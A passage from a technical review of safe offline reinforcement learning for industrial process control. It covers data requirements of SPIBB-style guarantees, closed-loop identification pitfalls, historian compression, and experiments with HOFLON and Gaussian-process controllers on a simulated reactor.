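The error level does need to be divided if the plant would install the controller because of an improvement on any one of several criteria, since each criterion adds another chance of a false success. *Nobody Puts Bonferroni in a Corner* (Schultzberg, 2026) gives an example with two such criteria and ten guardrails, where the error level should be divided by 2, not 12. The decision to stop a trial early also needs a correction that covers every criterion. With ten independent alarms, each with a 5% chance of going off by mistake, the chance of at least one false alarm is 40%.

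### When only the incumbent qualifies

Satija and colleagues also added more kinds of pit to the grid, each with its own penalty. With up to 17 criteria, Multi-Objective SPIBB could still improve on the baseline at some setting of the error budget. With more than 17 criteria, both methods tended to return the baseline.

More data can't always produce a policy that beats the incumbent on one criterion without doing worse on any other. No such policy exists if the incumbent already makes the best possible trade-off, which is more likely for a well-tuned controller than a neglected one.

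Allowing a small loss on each criterion lets more policies qualify, but the losses add up. In the example, suppose throughput falls by 5% while energy and off-spec product each rise by 5%. The reward is then 142.5 − 42 − 10.5 = 90, a loss of 10%. A plant that allows such losses should also keep a minimum for the total reward.

### Combining grade and recovery

Flotation plants face this kind of trade-off because, under the same conditions, a higher concentrate grade means a lower metal recovery. *Statistical Plant Trials* (Long, Taylor and Lumsden, 2012) explains that the smelter's terms usually fix the grade, and the plant maximises recovery at that grade. Recovery is then the reward, subject to a limit on grade.

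The zinc concentrate at the Rosebery mine in Australia was generally above the smelter's specification, so its grade could vary during a trial of magnetic conditioning, a treatment of the slurry before flotation. Long and colleagues developed a method that combines the changes in grade and recovery within each pair into one result, then applies a paired t-test. They found it very sensitive to combined changes and checked it on results from another plant.

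One way to combine grade and recovery is to convert the change in grade into recovery at the plant's usual rate of exchange. Suppose raising grade by one point normally lowers recovery by 1.5 points. A controller that raises recovery by 1 point and lowers grade by 0.5 has then gained only 0.25 points of recovery, because lowering grade by that much would normally raise recovery by 0.75 points.

Combining the criteria can also reduce noise. Suppose the differences within pairs have a standard deviation of 3 points for recovery and 2 for grade, with a correlation of −0.8. The standard deviation of the combined result is then 1.9, so to detect a gain of the same size, the trial needs only 40% as many pairs as a test of recovery alone.

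Two separate no-worse tests would reject any change that improves one criterion but worsens the other, even a profitable one. The combined test allows such changes, but because it uses a weighted sum, it would also allow the grade to fall below the smelter's specification if the other criterion improved enough. It therefore needs a separate limit on grade.

### Wear, workload and ease of explanation

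A no-worse guarantee for a criterion needs data on that criterion under the incumbent. The Industrial Benchmark calculates wear at every step, but operators of a real plant may discover it only at an inspection. If a valve fails about once a year under the incumbent, a 90-day trial without a failure rules out only rates above 12 failures a year at 95% confidence.

The FDA's guidance suggests including important outcomes that are too rare to test, such as deaths in some trials, in a combined measure and also planning a separate analysis of them. For a valve, the plant could use total travel or the number of reversals as a substitute for wear, since it can calculate both from historian data for either controller. Engineers would still have to check that the substitute predicts wear, because a controller that moved the valve less but held it at a damaging position would look better than it was.

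Operator workload is easier to reconstruct if the control system records manual setpoint changes and alarms. These counts should be read alongside the time each controller was in service, because an operator who switches off a troublesome controller may make fewer changes afterwards. The control system doesn't record phone calls or extra attention, so the plant would have to log them during the trial, under both controllers.

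Ease of explanation has no natural unit. Gu and colleagues note that industry is often sceptical of learned controllers because they are "black boxes", and their hybrid addresses this by leaving engineers with a PID loop and two fixed settings. For other controllers, a rough measure based on the sepsis study's rare-treatment penalty could be how often the controller makes a move that operators seldom made in the same conditions. The Yokkaichi controller would have scored badly on this at first, so requiring a new controller to be at least as familiar as the incumbent could have kept out a useful one. A plant could instead show operators recorded situations, ask them to predict each controller's next move, and compare how often they are right for each.

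## Why do the bounds become empty on a plant's historical data?

Researchers call a guarantee vacuous when it is true but still allows every loss a plant would care about. SPIBB's bound depends on N, the sample count below which it copies the baseline. Scholl and colleagues calculated how large N must be for their simulated boat near a waterfall, a tiny problem with 25 positions and five actions.

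They wanted to exclude a loss of more than 8. Leaving out the predicted improvement, that requires

N = [32 × Vmax² / (zeta² × (1 − gamma)²)] × log(2 × S × A × 2^S / delta)

With Vmax at 20, zeta at 8 and gamma at 0.95, the part in square brackets is 80,000. With delta at 0.05, the logarithm is 25.8, so N is about 2.07 million. The paper gives 1,832,114, but that figure requires a delta of 0.95, which would let the certificate fail 19 times in 20. At one sample a minute, 2.07 million samples of a single action in a single state take almost four years. Sampling all 125 combinations that often would take about 490 years.

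A loss of 8 is also large. The boat's baseline policy is worth 29.8 and paddling at random is worth 20.7, so a certified policy could still be only slightly better than paddling at random.

Researchers therefore choose N by experiment. Scholl and colleagues used N = 7 for SPIBB on the boat. At that setting, the theorem permits a loss of about 4,350, although no two policies can differ by more than about 40. N must reach about 83,000 before the bound rules out any possible loss. In May 2026, Galesloot and colleagues still described the data needed for each pair as substantial.

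Two parts of the formula account for most of the size of N. The factor (1 − gamma)² appears because an error in predicting the next state affects all later rewards. Ruling out a loss of the same share of Vmax would take 25 times as many samples at a discount factor of 0.99 as at 0.95. The term 2^S appears because the proof allows for errors in the probability of reaching any group of next states, and 25 states form about 34 million groups. On larger problems, N grows almost in proportion to the number of states.

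### A million steps on the boat

Scholl and colleagues also tested two methods whose bounds they could make meaningful. The first was their repaired Soft-SPIBB, with the error budget set so that the new policy could be at most 8 worse than the baseline. They calculated its uncertainty in two ways, one using only the range of possible returns and the other also using the observed variance. The second method, DUIPI, estimates the standard deviation of each action's value and subtracts a multiple of it from that value.

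The baseline in this test chose a random action 20% of the time and had a value of 29.5. The best possible policy had a value of 43.1. The table shows the average over the worst 1% of 10,000 runs, with the guaranteed minimum in brackets.

| Steps in the log | Time at one a minute | Repaired Soft-SPIBB, range only | Repaired Soft-SPIBB, with variance | DUIPI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 3.5 days | 29.6 (21.5) | 29.6 (21.5) | 29.7 (25.2) |
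| 50,000 | 35 days | 30.1 (21.5) | 30.3 (21.5) | 29.7 (28.2) |
| 100,000 | 69 days | 30.4 (21.5) | 30.9 (21.5) | 30.1 (29.5) |
| 500,000 | 347 days | 31.4 (21.5) | 33.7 (21.5) | 37.7 (37.2) |
| 1,000,000 | 1.9 years | 32.1 (21.5) | 35.4 (21.5) | 38.0 (37.6) |

More data improves the repaired Soft-SPIBB's policy but not its guarantee, which the user sets in advance through the error budget. Halving the budget raises the guaranteed minimum to 25.5 but lowers the result after a million steps from 35.4 to 33.2, even with the variance included. The bounds were supposed to hold in at least 99% of runs and held in all of them, which suggests that they are looser than necessary.

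DUIPI does much better, guaranteeing the baseline's own value after 100,000 steps and a large improvement after 500,000. But these guarantees assume that the value estimates are normally distributed, and they ignore correlations between the estimates' errors. With logs of up to 50,000 steps, DUIPI returned the baseline with its random moves removed. At 99.9% confidence instead of 99%, it did so for every log shorter than 500,000 steps.

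### An incumbent that never varies

The boat's baseline moved at random because Scholl and colleagues made it do so. Their original policy steered towards the middle of the river and always took the same action in the same position, so its log would have contained at most one action per position. Most control loops behave like that original policy. For such an incumbent, a short proof shows that SPIBB cannot change anything:

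1. In each state, the incumbent always takes the same action, so the log contains no examples of any other action there.
2. A count of zero is below any N, so SPIBB treats every other action as rare and copies the incumbent's probability for it, which is zero.
3. The probabilities in a state add up to 1, so the incumbent's own action keeps a probability of 1.

This holds in every state, for any N and any log length. SPIBB returns the incumbent exactly, so the certificate that the new policy is no worse is trivially true. The looser variant of Laroche and colleagues gives the same result because it may only lower the probability of a rare action. So does Soft-SPIBB, which assigns infinite uncertainty to an action with no samples.

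Importance sampling fails for a related reason. If the candidate always takes a different action from the current controller in some state, every recorded run that passes through that state gets a weight of zero, and the log has no runs that show the candidate's action there. If the candidate differs in every state, its estimated return is zero, however many runs the plant has recorded. When the reward is negative energy use, zero would be the best possible return, so engineers would have to shift the returns above zero before using the method.

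Real records often look more varied than this, but the variety can be misleading. In *Uncertainty-Aware Hybrid Offline Reinforcement Learning with Online Action Selection*, Chan, Evripidou and colleagues (2026) point out that a proportional-integral (PI) controller's actions depend on its accumulated error, which is therefore part of the state. Suppose the log records only temperature. At 80 °C the valve might be 40% open on one day and 45% open on another, because the reactor had been warm for longer on the second day. SPIBB would treat these as two actions in the same state and might favor one of them, even though they occurred under different conditions. A larger log would not remove that difference.

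### What feedback does to the records

Engineers who build models from plant data have long known this problem as closed-loop identification. Suppose that a reactor's temperature deviation changes from one minute to the next as follows:

next deviation = 0.9 × deviation − 0.05 × extra cooling-valve opening

The controller opens the valve 2 points for every degree of deviation. Under that rule, the next deviation is 0.8 times the present one. The records fit equally well with a model in which the valve does nothing and the next deviation is simply 0.8 × deviation. They also fit 0.7 × deviation + 0.05 × valve opening, in which cooling heats the reactor. No amount of data from this controller can distinguish the three models, because the valve opening is always exactly twice the deviation. BCOOLER had a similar problem. Its networks learned to predict energy use almost without regard to the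 settings.

Changing the controller solves this problem. If engineers retune the loop to open the valve 4 points per degree, the next deviation becomes 0.7 times the present one, and only the true model fits the data from both before and after the change. Adding an independent signal to the valve or the setpoint also works. *Identifiability of linear dynamic networks* (2016) confirms that a single loop with such a signal at the process input meets its conditions for recovering the plant. Textbooks give these as the classical remedies, along with using a controller complex enough that its output is not a simple function of the measurements in the model.

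Disturbances cause a further error. On hourly averages, opening the same valve by 1 point lowers the temperature by 0.5 degrees. When hot feed would raise the temperature by 4 degrees, the controller opens the valve 4 points, and the temperature settles 2 degrees too high. Cold feed does the opposite. In the records, the valve is therefore open widest when the reactor is hottest, and a simple regression gives the wrong estimate that opening the valve by 1 point raises the temperature by 0.5 degrees.

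*Small Noise Analysis of Non-Parametric Closed-Loop Identification* (2024) divides the methods into three groups. Direct methods fit the plant model as if there were no feedback. Indirect methods estimate how the whole loop responds to an outside signal, then use the known controller to work out the plant model. Joint input-output methods estimate how both the valve and the temperature respond to the outside signal. In the example, adding 1 point to the controller's output leaves the valve 0.5 points further open and the temperature 0.25 degrees lower, so the valve's true effect is −0.25 / 0.5 = −0.5 degrees per point.

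Direct methods can also succeed, but they need a correct model of the disturbances. *Neural Closed-Loop Identification of Nonlinear Systems with Stability and Generalization Guarantees* (2026) notes that with a wrong noise model, these methods fail to identify the true plant even with infinite data, and even when the plant is linear. *Neural Identification of Feedback-Stabilized Nonlinear Systems* (2025) states that they apply only when the plant model is stable, which excludes a reactor that would run away without its controller. *Regression techniques for subspace-based black-box state-space system identification* (2013) states that direct methods also commonly assume a delay of at least one sample somewhere in the loop. Hourly averages break that assumption because the controller reacts within the hour.

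A confidence bound measures only how far chance might have moved the estimate, so it does not reveal any of these errors, and with more data it converges to the wrong value.

### How much information a year of records contains

Consecutive readings also repeat much of the same information. If each minute's reading has a correlation of 0.99 with the one before, and the correlation fades steadily over longer gaps, the number of independent readings that would estimate an average equally well is

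525,600 × (1 − 0.99) / (1 + 0.99) ≈ 2,600

for a full year of minute data. Recording the same signal every second would give 31.5 million readings, still worth about 2,600 independent ones.

This reduction doesn't always apply to SPIBB's counts. If the state includes everything that matters, each next state is a fresh random draw, so every sample counts in full. But if the state leaves out feed quality or fouling, 60 consecutive minutes in the same state count for closer to one observation than 60. With the full reduction, collecting the 2.07 million samples for one action in one state would take about 780 years instead of four.

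Many historians also compress their data. They store a reading only when it departs from the expected line by more than a set tolerance, and fill the gaps with straight lines when someone requests the data. Suppose a historian stored 80 °C at 10:00 and 81 °C at 10:10. A request for minute data returns eleven readings, nine of them interpolated. The reading for 10:05 is 80.5 °C, although the temperature may have stayed at 80 °C until 10:09. A valve move at 10:05 then appears to follow a rise that may not have happened yet. Compression can also remove small valve moves, which may be the only variation a learner could have used.

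Other actions never reach the historian. *Safe Deployment of Offline Reinforcement Learning via Input Convex Action Correction* assumes that plant data may come from any unknown mixture of manual operation and supervisory control. Suppose raising a setpoint gains 1 unit of margin, but half the time an operator also adjusts a hand valve that has no sensor, which brings the gain to 4. The log shows an average gain of 2.5 for raising the setpoint, but a new controller that only raises the setpoint will gain 1.

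Drift limits how much historical data is useful. Suppose the margin in the running example rises by 2 units a year for unmeasured reasons, and an engineer wants to know the incumbent's present average. A longer record averages out more noise but includes older, lower margins. If shifts are independent and their margins have a standard deviation of 8, the most accurate estimate uses about the last 16 weeks. Adding older records makes the estimate worse unless the engineer can model the drift.

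### Tighter bounds and shared probabilities

Some of the data requirement comes from the proofs, and a tighter proof can reduce it. *More for Less* (Wienhöft, Suilen and colleagues, 2023) replaces each transition that has many possible outcomes with a chain of yes-or-no questions. If an action can lead to states A, B or C, the first question is whether the plant moved to A, and if it didn't, the second is whether it moved to B. Each question involves only one probability, so the 2^S disappears from the formula, and N grows with the logarithm of the number of states rather than the number itself. The chain is used only in the proof, so SPIBB runs as before. A second version calculates the exact width of the interval around each probability, assuming that all values of the probability were equally likely before the data were seen.

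The table gives the results for the boat, with delta at 0.05 and a permitted loss of 8.

| Bound | Samples per action and state | Time at one a minute |
|---|---|---|
| SPIBB's original bound | 2.07 million | 3.9 years |
| Yes-or-no chain | 1.18 million | 2.2 years |
| Yes-or-no chain with exact intervals | About 0.87 million | 1.7 years |

The saving is larger on bigger problems, but the totals are still impractical. For 100 states and four actions, with a permitted loss of a tenth of Vmax and delta at 0.1, SPIBB's formula requires about 100 million samples per pair. Wienhöft and colleagues still need more than 10 million, which would take more than 19 years to collect at one a minute. In their experiments they therefore chose an ordinary small N for SPIBB, calculated the loss it permitted, and used their own bounds to find the smaller N that permitted the same loss. On the grid problem,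 the version with exact intervals began to beat the baseline with about half as much data. Although the guarantee was already vacuous, the smaller N makes SPIBB less cautious without weakening it further.

Engineering knowledge can reduce the data needed by far more. *Data-Efficient Safe Policy Improvement Using Parametric Structure* (Engelen, Pérez and Suilen, 2025) describes a method that lets the user state that certain transitions have the same probabilities, without knowing what those probabilities are. If three identical pumps each have 80 recorded starts, the method counts 240 starts for each pump, which passes a threshold of 200 that none would pass alone.

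The method also removes actions that cannot be optimal. For each action, it calculates the total reward that would follow if every random outcome were favourable. It discards the action if another would earn more even with every outcome unfavourable. This step needs no data, only a list of the possible transitions and their rewards. A more exact version proved impractical. On the grid problem, one solver took six hours to find that it could not remove a single action, and another stopped without an answer after 12 hours.

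The researchers tested the practical methods on five simulated problems, with 1,024 logs of each size. Sharing probabilities reduced the data needed by a factor of more than 100 on the grid and on a 20-round game of rock-paper-scissors against a biased opponent. But the permitted losses remained large. In the game, the bound was 41 when N was 200 and 19 when N was 1,000. If a win scores 1 and a loss −1, two policies can differ by at most 40, so the bound of 41 excludes nothing. On a simulated taxi problem, the permitted loss was 2,895.

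On three of the problems, some logs led to policies worse than the baseline. The losses were more severe than with ordinary SPIBB because sharing let one wrong estimate affect several actions at once. Raising N reduced the problem. The assumption itself could also be wrong at a plant, since three pumps of the same model may have the same failure rate when new but not after one of them has run dry.

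### Test moves and simulators

A plant can add the missing variation by deliberately making and recording small random moves. This makes a certificate possible in principle, but not soon. In the boat test with 20% random actions, the baseline took each action it didn't prefer only 4% of the time. Even with the yes-or-no bound, collecting 1.18 million samples of one such action would take 56 years if the boat stayed in one state, or about 1,400 years if it divided its time equally among the 25 positions.

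Test moves are far more useful when engineers assume a simple model. Suppose that every hour they randomly add or subtract 2 points on the cooling valve from the earlier example, and that disturbances otherwise give the temperature an independent standard deviation of 1 degree from hour to hour. The moves would shift the temperature by half a degree each way, and after 67 days the engineers would know the valve's effect to within about 20%. The trial is this short because they assume that temperature responds in proportion to the valve, which leaves one number to estimate. SPIBB makes no assumption about how neighbouring states relate, so it has to estimate every state separately. However, the simple model may fail badly near a limit, where the response is no longer proportional.

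A simulator can supply unlimited samples, which removes sampling error but not the simulator's own errors. If it predicts 104 for the new controller and 100 for the incumbent, and each figure could be off by up to 3, the real difference could be anywhere from −2 to 10. Engineers can check the incumbent's figure against plant records, but they can't check the new controller's figure until it has run. *Safe Deployment of Offline Reinforcement Learning via Input Convex Action Correction* also argues that detailed dynamic simulators are expensive to build and maintain, so most processes will not have one.

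### Staying near the data without a guarantee

Some process-control methods use the same caution as safe policy improvement without trying to certify the result. *HOFLON*, a method for start-ups and grade changes, predicts each action's reward assuming that the plant then continues as it did historically. It recognises unfamiliar actions with an autoencoder, a neural network trained to compress and reconstruct its inputs, which tends to reconstruct unfamiliar ones badly. At every step, the controller searches for the action with the highest predicted reward, minus penalties for unfamiliarity and for large moves.

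The start-up data came from 100 simulated runs of a polymerisation reactor under PI control, each with 200 half-hour steps. HOFLON's average reward per start-up was 13,044, against 10,135 for the historical runs and 10,583 for Implicit Q-Learning. But the researchers had drawn new controller gains at random for every historical run, and this kind of variation makes closed-loop data informative. Records from a plant that has kept the same tuning for years lack it. Even with varied tuning, a reactor that starts up once a month would take more than eight years to record 100 start-ups.

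In November 2026, Chan and colleagues examined how much HOFLON's unfamiliarity penalty contributes. In one typical state, the penalty varied by at most 0.024 units across all possible actions, while the predicted reward varied by 247. Even so, removing the penalty caused 4 of 15 start-ups to fail. The predictions came from decision trees, which give many neighbouring actions the same value, so the small penalty determined which of those actions HOFLON chose.

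They then replaced both the trees and the autoencoder with a Gaussian process. Their controller maximises the predicted reward minus kappa standard deviations, with the same penalty for large moves. In the table, a start-up counts as failed if its total reward is below 6,000. The temperature setpoint was 350 K.

| Controller | Failed start-ups | Median reward | Lowest reward | Highest temperature, K |
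|---|---|---|---|---|
| Historical PI control | 4 of 100 | 11,017 | 5,752 | 360 |
| HOFLON without the unfamiliarity penalty | 4 of 15 | 13,020 | −2,782 | 375 |
| HOFLON | 0 of 15 | 13,393 | 12,411 | 364 |
| Gaussian process, kappa 0 | 13 of 15 | −261,594 | −261,752 | 568 |
| Gaussian process, kappa 3 | 0 of 15 | 13,464 | 13,398 | 356 |

The historical coolant temperature had stayed between 340 and 345 K. With kappa at 0, the controller ignored uncertainty and typically set the coolant to its maximum of 400 K after about ten hours, in conditions where the model had no data. The reaction then ran away, so this was much more dangerous than keeping the incumbent controller.

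Chan and colleagues also derive a bound relative to historical practice. If the true value of every relevant action lies within kappa standard deviations of its prediction, the new controller's value falls short of the historical value by at most

average of (2 × kappa × standard deviation + move penalty) / (1 − gamma)

The average covers the historical actions in the states the new controller visits. On held-out runs the median standard deviation was 4.3. The permitted loss is then 258, with kappa at 3, gamma at 0.9 and the move penalty left out. A reactor that holds its setpoints perfectly has a value of 500, so the bound is loose but not vacuous.

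The researchers call it a heuristic justification, not a performance guarantee. Three standard deviations give 99.87% confidence for one action chosen in advance, but the controller searches several hundred actions at every step and may pick one whose value the model overestimates. The bound also assumes that the historical controllers' actions depended only on the recorded state, which is false for PI controllers.

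Accurate predictions on the log do not show that the standard deviations are right elsewhere. Chan and colleagues tried a second Gaussian process with a different kernel. It predicted held-out historical returns about as accurately as the first, but at a kappa of 1.5 the controller using it settled well away from the recorded conditions and earned a median of 8,648. With the first Gaussian process, the controller earned more than 13,400 at every kappa from 0.5 to 3. Operators with only the plant's historical log would have had little reason to prefer one version to the other.

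All the tests used one simulated reactor with a fixed starting state and unchanging equipment. The researchers also chose kappa using the same three sequences of measurement noise on which they reported the results. Even if the 15 start-ups had been independent, zero failures would rule out only failure rates above 18% at 95% confidence, so the tests could not show that the failure rate was no higher than the historical controllers' 4%.
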